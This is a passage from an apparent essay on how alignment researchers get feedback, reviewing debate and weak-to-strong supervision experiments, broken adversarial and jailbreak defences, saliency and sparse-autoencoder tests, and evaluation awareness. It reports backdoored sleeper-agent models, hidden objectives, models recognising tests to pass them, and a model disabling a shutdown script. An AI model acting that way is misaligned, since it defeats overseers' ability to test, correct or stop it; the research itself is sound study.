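| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

People who had read the stories would have scored at least about 89%, so human judges of debates did almost as well without reading them. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges of debates more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer benefited more, but it made judges of consultancy less accurate. If the result for debate held generally, developers could train models to win debates and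 expect judges to become more accurate, even where nobody knew the right answer.

The judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story, whereas a superhuman system would also reason better than its judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, using language models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters.

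Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not, though the judge did better still when given the article. The success with the stories may therefore have come largely from quotations that gave the judge missing information, so we learn less from it about whether debate can make up for weaker reasoning.

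Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. They had only prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory concerns models trained to win debates, and their judges had much more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments. These are reasonable objections to treating the result as a refutation, but they also mean the experiment did not test debate's central claim, that training makes honest arguments win.

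In another version, the model chose which answer to defend. Judges questioning a single consultant were as likely to believe it when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but accepted right ones slightly less often. Most people who use AI talk to one model, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. It cites an earlier study of human consultants, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

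### As the gap widens

The chess results suggested that supervision works less well as the gap between teacher and student widens, which would remove one reason to expect it to work across gaps larger than researchers can test. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for images, using AlexNet models trained for different lengths of time as teachers. The student recovered a large share of the gap when the teacher's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, but that share fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

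The pattern varies by task. On language questions, Burns and colleagues found that the share of the performance gap recovered rose as the student grew, although it fell with weaker teachers. Researchers therefore cannot use a curve from one task to predict another, and they don't yet know which tasks are most like supervising a superhuman system.

Theorists have begun to explain when a weak teacher is good enough. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that they depend mainly on the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to do well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Training also has to stop before the student fits the teacher's mistakes too closely. People judging work they barely understand may not have confidence that matches their accuracy. In the Anthropic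 experiment, using the chatbot made participants more accurate on exam questions but doubled the average mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy.

A student also gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. If this continues, replacing human supervisors with AI models may help less than the models' individual scores suggest, because the supervisor and the system it oversees will tend to miss the same things.

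Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well supervision works as the gap in strength between the supervisor and the supervised model grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which a supervisor tries to catch or outwit a stronger opponent, then fitted curves to the results. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%.

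They applied these curves to a chain of supervision, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. For a final system 400 points above the first supervisor, they estimated the chance of success at about 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games (the party game Mafia, finding flaws hidden in code, and a war game). The chances fell further for stronger systems.

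These estimates depend on simple games and on curves that may not continue beyond the models tested. Real supervisors could also combine several methods or refuse to use a system they could not check. Even so, the work gives researchers curves they can check against each new generation of models, in place of a vague disagreement about whether supervision will keep up.

### Models that already exceed the experts

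Cotra's sandwiching method needs people who know more than the model, and on some tasks there are no longer any. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored above the 90% that Bowman and colleagues had used as their estimate for experts on MMLU, and that it did better than people with doctorates on a set of difficult science questions. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, one more than the best human team. By October 2026, another OpenAI model was producing research mathematics faster than mathematicians could check it.

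Superhuman systems to test on therefore now exist, if "superhuman" means better than experts at a particular kind of task. Premise 3 is still true of systems that exceed the best people at nearly everything, and exam questions are a narrow test even of medicine or science. But researchers can use narrowly superhuman models to study supervision when the supervisor really is less capable than the model, without choosing amateurs as supervisors or hiding a story from the judge.

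In some of these domains, an exact check can replace the experts at the end of the experiment. For example, mathematicians could use debate to judge a model's informal proofs without seeing any Lean code, and researchers could then compare the mathematicians' verdicts with a computer's check of the same arguments. Programmers could judge code before running hidden tests. In Go, amateurs could train a model to give advice, and a much stronger program could score that advice afterwards. The researchers would have to keep these checks out of training, as Cotra wanted to do with the experts.

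But exact checks exist mainly for tasks where people need supervision least. Nothing like Lean exists for judging economic policy or whether a model's plan serves its users' interests. If a model surpassed every expert at such a task, researchers would struggle even to establish that it had. They would have to assume that a method that worked in mathematics and programming also works where they cannot check it. That assumption would be more credible if the method had already worked on very different tasks without adjustment.

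### Models trained to misbehave

Tests of knowledge do not show what happens when a model works against its supervisors, so researchers have deliberately trained some models to misbehave. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, did not. Such experiments test whether developers could detect or remove a fault if a model had one, but not how likely the fault is to arise. Implanted faults may also differ from natural ones.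 Researchers implant a fault by training the model on many chosen examples, which may leave a distinct trace or link the behaviour to a simple trigger. A fault that develops during ordinary training could be closely connected to the model's useful abilities, and nobody would know in advance when it would appear. Auditors who can find implanted faults may therefore miss natural ones, and even if an implanted fault survives safety training, a natural one might not.

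## When results from real models mislead

The feedback-loop argument favours work on real models because experiments should expose researchers' mistakes, but experiments do this only if they measure what the researchers care about. Researchers in several parts of machine learning had plenty of results from real networks and still drew the wrong conclusions. In terms of the earlier model of drift, the results strongly corrected their beliefs, but towards a wrong target.

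### Defences that passed their own tests

After researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, many people proposed defences. Researchers usually test a defence by searching for changes that might fool the classifier, then counting how many of the altered images it still gets right. The search normally follows the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

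*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradient, some deliberately and some by accident, so the search that relied on it missed harmful changes that still existed. Searches that worked around the problem defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives the share of altered images that four of the defended classifiers got right.

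| Defence | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding pixel colours, with training on altered images | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image first (best version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image closer to typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 33% | 0% |

The original tests measured whether a particular search could find a harmful change, not whether one existed. In one paper's results, images designed to fool a different network reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 67%, while an attacker with full knowledge of the defended network apparently reduced it only to 80%. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the test with full knowledge must have been a poor one. Athalye and colleagues suggest other checks, such as letting the attacker change an image without limit. That attack should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is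 at fault.

Two defences that relied on training with altered images held up, though the better of them still got only 47% right.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because most new defences still turned out not to work. Almost no papers on defences in 2017 included tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated every one. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they hadn't chosen them based on whether the attacks succeeded.

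The defences' designers had adopted the recommended kind of test and still got the wrong answer. Many had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had searched for images that scored highly on a measure only loosely related to fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search could have missed images that fooled it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, and concluded that the designers had lacked a good method rather than good tools.

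The same thing has happened with language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Failed attacks can't prove that a defence works, however many there are, because a single successful attack would refute it. Tests can't prove that an AI system will never try to seize power for the same reason. Developers can learn a lot when a system fails a test, but the value of a pass depends on how hard the testers looked for a failure.

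### Explanations that did not depend on the network

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye. If a network labeled an image "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the explanation looked right.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's reasoning should change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

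Other methods gave mixed results. A person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the map also gives each pixel a sign, which shows whether it counts for or against the answer, and these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A person looking only at the outline would have missed this change.

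In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and some of the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. People inspecting the maps had judged whether each one matched their idea of what was important, which did not show whether it had anything to do with the network.

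*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the new test had a weakness too, because its results depend on the images used. The experimenters created pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label each picture by only one of them, so they knew which object a correct map should highlight. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. The earlier failure was real, but it did not show that the method was useless everywhere.

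Researchers can now use the randomisation test to check their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new method for explaining image classifications and reports that the method's maps change greatly when the network's weights are random. That result would mean the maps depend on the network, but they could still misrepresent how it reached its answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

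Researchers who study the inside of language models have a similar difficulty, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Many of them have worked on sparse autoencoders. At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. They have mainly measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the list from a given number of entries, and how easily someone can describe what each entry responds to.

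In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make something new possible. In 2017 Dewey had proposed a similar test for MIRI's theory.

The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds for the final test. The test prompts included harmful requests with new wording meant to get past safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful. For comparison, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state.

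Even on unfamiliar prompts, the probe rated a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry could not even fit the training examples. One that used about twenty entries fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful entries would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

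The autoencoders were also discarding useful information. When the team trained probes on the rebuilt internal state instead of the original, performance on familiar prompts fell by less than 0.003, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, a loss that an evaluator using only familiar prompts would have missed.

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for the autoencoders. From the dictionary entries, they learned that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a classifier could have done well just by looking for question marks. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. They couldn't tell why the autoencoders did worse. The method may be flawed, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts.

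Other researchers found much the same, so the evidence doesn't rest on one disappointing task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, including the discovery of accidental patterns in data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal state may be a poor guide to how well it performs on tasks people care about. So for years researchers could improve that accuracy without knowing whether the method was becoming more useful.

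The DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool and did not advise everyone else to stop. Its leader then argued for a broader change of approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025). Researchers would choose measurable tasks on current models that connect to specific safety goals, instead of trying to understand a model completely. These tasks give better feedback than measuring how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal state, as long as they really connect to the safety goal.

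### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models an overall capability score based on twelve benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

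| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31% |
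| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so a high score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA adds little to what we already know from a model's capability score. The same was true of around half of the safety benchmarks. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these benchmarks, and report progress on safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

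The way researchers score calibration shows how this can happen by accident. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, and E is the average over all answers. The first part measures miscalibration, but the second mostly reflects accuracy. A calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse than the 0.10 scored by an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% confidence. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure using only the first part.

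A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If it measures something that matters, that property will probably improve as models do, and researchers can work on something else. The benchmark can also fairly compare two methods on the same model. Anthropic's sandwiching experiment used questions from QuALITY to compare people with and without a chatbot, and the correlation across models does not undermine that comparison. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Their figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Some older tests of resistance to misleading text may once have measured something distinct but now mostly track capability.

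They conclude in favour of experiment. For most areas, they list plausible verbal arguments for and against treating the area as separate from capability, and say that such arguments predicted the measured correlations poorly. They call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research with machine learning, though they accept that speculation can help identify possible failures.

However, Ren and colleagues' own results partly support MIRI's distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. Scores on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, rose with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave got worse. They notice this difference between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measurement. Here, theory suggested measuring the two separately, and the measurements showed a large difference.

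In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Behavioural evidence becomes less useful as this ability improves, because a model may behave differently in situations it classifies as real.

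Suppose a harmless model passes every test, while a harmful one passes any test it recognises and has a 50% chance of failing any other. If the harmful model never recognises tests, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent ones. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, that figure rises to about 60%. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely would, after seeing ten passes, put the chance that the model is harmful at about 0.1% in the first case and 37% in the second, even though the test results are identical. More tests help little if the model recognises them all for the same reason.

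In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. People scored 0.92. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

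Models sometimes say without being asked that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, so Anthropic's researchers also suppressed internal patterns associated with being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. Nanda cites this work as a case where a simple way of adjusting a model's internal state worked better than complex ones. The experiment gave some evidence of how the model would act if it thought a situation was real, but only if the researchers had found the right patterns.

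Recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, apparently knew they were being scored. A model may also do something harmful in a test because it sees the scenario as a game, so bad behaviour in an obvious test is imperfect evidence too. But if a model is hiding its goals, as in a treacherous turn, recognising tests lets it pass them, and researchers should expect models to get better at recognising tests as their general capability grows.

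### The charge of choosing easy problems

Researchers can also get accurate feedback on a question that matters little. In December 2024, John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* accused most alignment researchers of working on such questions. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

He thinks selection is the main cause. In his example, Alice spends a few months on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small, tangible results. Bob feels he is making progress and funders can see his output, so he continues. This can happen even if Bob and his funders are careful.

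The effect could be large. Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly divided between hard and easy problems, and each year 60% of those on hard problems leave but only 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 92% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. This result doesn't depend on how important the problems are. Wentworth accepts this, and says that under his model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

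He also offers a psychological explanation, using another imaginary researcher, Carol. She realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, as in ARC's vault example. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then justifies her choice, for instance by saying that partial progress will help or that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

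Wentworth also thinks AI companies favour theories that let them keep building. If one expert tells a chief executive that alignment is incompatible with a race, and another holds views that leave some room for racing, the chief executive has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

The essay largely assumes the central claim, that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and links to arguments elsewhere. Its account of selection is plausible whether or not that claim is true. But its account of Carol's motives is hard to test, because any reason she gives for her choice can count as another excuse. ARC's turn to small networks, where it gets quick feedback, could be a retreat from a hard problem or a sensible first step, and nobody can tell which from the decision alone.

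Wentworth's remedy has a similar weakness. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD, because he has seen such people quickly find approaches to the hard problems. But if nobody can test solutions to those problems, an approach that looks promising may not lead to one. The people best placed to argue that it will are those who believe they have found a good approach, and Kahneman and Klein would not accept their confidence as evidence.

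### How well experiments correct experiments

Defenders of experimental work can point out that other experiments exposed the failures described above. Athalye and colleagues posted their results before the 2018 conference took place. The randomisation test exposed the problem with Guided Backpropagation about four years after the method appeared, which is still fast compared with many disputes in philosophy. These corrections didn't require a superhuman system, and they changed what researchers did next.

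This is a good reply to the claim that misleading results make experiments pointless, but it does not show that experimental research will correct itself everywhere. Adebayo's team could randomise a network and know that a faithful map should change, and the DeepMind team knew which prompts were harmful. But researchers who want to know whether a capable model is hiding its intentions have no labelled examples of deception that arose naturally in such a model, and the model may recognise their tests. Models with implanted faults are only a partial substitute for those examples.

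One reply to Wentworth is that work on easy problems produces tools for hard ones. Anthropic gives training on human feedback as an example, though people have disputed whether it counts as safety research. Anthropic says its later work on debate, automated searches for bad behaviour and training models to follow written principles would have been impossible without it. The history supports the claim that one method led to others. The dispute is over whether any of them will help with a superhuman system, and Wentworth would say that a long series of useful tools can still lead away from that problem.

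Anthropic describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If this warning is right, we should expect a decade of successful experiments on weaker models in either case, so good results should not settle which scenario we are in.

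Anthropic also says that in a pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques will be a key sign that the problem is insoluble. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, because if the techniques seem to work on every model until the last one, that sign will come too late. Anthropic's answer is to keep acting as if the scenario might be pessimistic until there is enough evidence that it is not, and to develop better ways of measuring how safe a system is. Before anyone relies on those measurements, they will need the same kind of scrutiny that the classifier defences and saliency maps eventually received.

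## What feedback is required, and whether research should wait for it

The designers of image-classifier defences made serious mistakes despite plenty of experimental results, while cryptographers found the error in a quantum algorithm that no existing machine could run. Being able to test work on a real model is therefore an unreliable sign that researchers will correct their mistakes. It matters more whether the feedback meets five conditions.

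Feedback requires a result that the researcher does not control and that is much more likely if the claim being tested is true than if a rival claim is. The result must also transfer to the system people care about and arrive while they can still use it. People must then change their work in response.

Feedback that fails any of these conditions can leave an error in place. When people judged saliency maps by eye, the verdict came largely from them rather than from the maps. The straight-line experiment on MNIST gave a correct result that did not transfer to larger networks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives an example of slow response in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Cryptographers knew in 1996 that MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

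### What a passed test is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety method works, and the method then passes a test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(works | pass) = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Here a is the chance that a working method passes a test, and b is the chance that a faulty one does. The table compares two tests that a working method passes 90% of the time.

| Chance that a faulty method passes | Probability that the method works, after a pass | After a failure |
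|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 20% | 66% | 5% |

Most faulty methods pass the easier test, so passing it is only weak evidence that a method works. Thirteen independent passes of that test would provide as much evidence as one pass of the harder test. A researcher who reports only that a method passed leaves out the most important number, which is how often faulty methods pass the same test.

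To make a test harder for faulty methods to pass, researchers have to consider why a faulty method might pass. Similarly, when a model misbehaves, they have to consider different explanations for its behavior. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. A desire to survive might explain this, but so might confusion about which instruction took priority.

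The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion, and then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority. The model complied every time. That result is likely if the model had been confused and less likely if it had been trying to avoid shutdown, so this simple second test distinguished between the explanations better than the first. It did not rule out the second explanation, because a model that recognised it was being tested might also have complied.

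A good test of a present model provides less evidence about a superhuman model than about the present one. Suppose that half the methods that work on present models will also work on a superhuman system, and that none of the others will. The method in the example then has a 15% chance of working on the superhuman system before any test, and a 33% chance after it passes the harder test. The test is worth running because it more than doubles the chance, but the 66% figure applies only to present models.

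### Which research people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they only have to see whether a number has improved, such as a model's error in predicting text or how often it cheats on a task. In what he calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was interesting and what its results mean, but they can test one interpretation against another. In conceptual research, they can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it.

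He regards experimental alignment research as normal science with unusually good access to its subject. Neuroscientists can observe only a little of a living brain at once, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers can examine everything inside a model and repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it.

Carlsmith expects that safely building a superhuman system will require more conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) without major conceptual advances. This is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The experimental research that leads to it would also make people better at judging conceptual work.

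He suggests several such experiments. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and check its forecasts against later events.

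These experiments have known answers, so the researcher doesn't control their results. But the results may not transfer. A method that helps readers find planted mistakes may not help them find ones nobody planted, especially if the readers and the AI share the same false assumption.

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought he should instead have distinguished between results that are easy to verify and results that are hard to verify. One gave the example of asking an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea. If the AI names one, a researcher can usually check whether it is right, but there is no comparable way to check the AI's claim that nothing is missing. A company could therefore train an AI to produce useful ideas that people can verify, and still not know how many others the AI had missed.

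Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but replied that experiments and formal methods are among the main ways to make verification easy. Both points are right, but sorting research by how easy it is to verify, as the critics do, is better for deciding what to trust. A reader can check a short counterexample to a definition in minutes, even though it is conceptual research. An experiment to find out whether a model hides its intentions is empirical, but perhaps nobody can tell whether it worked.

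Another reader pointed out that feedback also settles disputes. A few geologists inferred from indirect evidence that continents move, then gathered more direct evidence until the rest had to agree. Philosophers seldom have such evidence, so a bad idea can survive and its supporters can keep hiring one another. Alignment researchers have had the same difficulty. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had been unable to decide for ten years whether he or Paul Christiano was right, although both were honest. Yudkowsky thought it would be even harder to judge alignment research produced by AI systems that might be lying.

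### Measurable tasks as a check

Nanda's team proposed a way to keep research on the inner workings of models focused on useful goals. Researchers first choose a goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI, such as detecting a model that secretly works against its developers. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that should become possible if they are getting closer to the goal. Before starting, they ask whether success on the task would make them more confident of progress towards the goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

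The proposal lets researchers explore out of curiosity, without a task, for a fixed period, and the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Afterwards they look for a task that their findings make easier. If they can't find one after a real effort, that is a bad sign. The task can also test understanding directly, as when auditors try to discover an objective that someone else has trained into a model.

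A proxy task meets the condition on control and usually gives quick results, but it can fail the condition on transfer. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits in its reasoning that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team therefore recommends regularly looking for ways that success on the task could fail to advance the goal.

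*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and a measurable score, because they end up putting the score first. Its example is a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. Nobody can trace which part of the state produced the description, and the tool may invent the reasoning that people want to monitor, so it gives neither understanding nor reliable control. The essay concludes that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

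That conclusion is too strong, because the tests of sparse autoencoders gave a score and also raised new questions about how models represent harmful intent. But the worry about scores is reasonable if funders reward nothing else.

Other critics thought that looking for a quick route to usefulness would steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Nanda's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. One defender of modest projects added that most progress comes from small improvements. This argument is more persuasive to people who think small improvements can greatly reduce the risk, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

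### Five kinds of research compared

The table applies the five conditions to research from earlier sections. It asks whether the available feedback can correct claims about superhuman systems.

| Research | Outside the researcher's control? | Separates the claim from its rivals? | Transfers? | Arrives in time? | Do people act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about agents | Yes | Yes for the mathematics, no for whether real systems fit it | Only if the system fits the definitions | Yes | Theorists do, developers seldom |
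| Search for counterexamples | Partly, since people judge what is plausible | A counterexample does, a failed search does so weakly | Yes, if the imagined case can occur | Yes | Yes, at ARC |
| Weak-to-strong experiment | Yes | Failure does so better than success | Unknown | Yes | Yes, researchers revise their methods |
| Interpretability result | Yes, if someone knows the right answer | Yes, if the test includes simpler methods | Unknown | Yes | Yes, at Google DeepMind |
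| Plan for superintelligence | Yes, once someone carries it out | Yes | Needs no transfer | Perhaps too late | Perhaps nobody can |

The two kinds of work done on paper and the two kinds done on models differ less sharply in the feedback they get than the feedback-loop argument would imply. Theorists get prompt feedback on their reasoning but little on their assumptions, while experimenters get prompt feedback on present models but little on later ones.

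Researchers can also use one kind of work to check another. For example, ARC's theorists worried that models might say what their supervisors believe. This failure was specific enough to measure, and the weak-to-strong experiments partly tested for it.

The decisive test of a plan for superintelligence could end in catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run that test, but denies that this makes experimental research inadequate, because people often predict behaviour they have not observed. For example, before he hands his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him with it.

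The analogy shows that it is possible to predict behavior without the final test, but people know a great deal about how others behave when holding knives. Nobody has observed how a range of AI systems behave when they have real opportunities to take over. Evidence from weaker systems can partly make up for this lack of evidence if motives stay similar as systems become more capable.

### The case for waiting

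According to premise 5, researchers should either put their effort into work they can test or wait. In 2017, Kaufman gave two reasons why waiting might be better: safety research gets easier as people learn more about AI and computers improve, and later researchers are less likely to work on something that turns out not to apply. Early work can lay foundations for later work, but after talking to researchers he leaned towards thinking the advantages of waiting were larger.

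His reasoning supports only half of premise 5. He was discussing efforts to make existing machine-learning systems safer, which is the testable work that the premise recommends. If human-level AI is far away and will be very different from present models, experiments on those models may become obsolete too. The case for waiting therefore applies to most early alignment research, whether or not anyone can test it.

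Kaufman still wanted the field to grow slowly and steadily, because if safety became urgent, the world would need researchers who already knew how to do the work. He also feared that machine-learning researchers would come to see safety as something other people did, the way cryobiologists came to see freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them. And because forecasting is hard, there might be little warning before AI systems became extremely capable.

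In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed the timing of work on existential risk in general. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant risks, since it is hard to know which research will be useful decades later. He concluded that early effort should go mostly to choosing a direction, improving people's skills and attracting more people, and that research on particular risks should come later. On this view, a thought experiment about superhuman systems could be worth doing early if it changes which problems people study, even if its details turn out to be wrong.

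### The case against waiting

Ord also recognised that some research has serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before. Extra people cannot shorten such work much. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 years of one researcher's time, and better tools will make researchers three times as productive in five years. By waiting, the funder gets the equivalent of 300 years of work at today's pace. But if the problem has eight steps that each take a year, and the answer must be ready in ten years, a project that starts five years from now can complete only five of the steps, however many people it hires.

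Nobody knows how much alignment research is serial in this way. MIRI thought the research needed basic theory before anyone could choose a design, which suggests many sequential steps. Experimenters, however, can often run several projects in parallel, and better tools might shorten each step. The case for starting early is strongest where a later stage needs an idea that takes people a long time to find.

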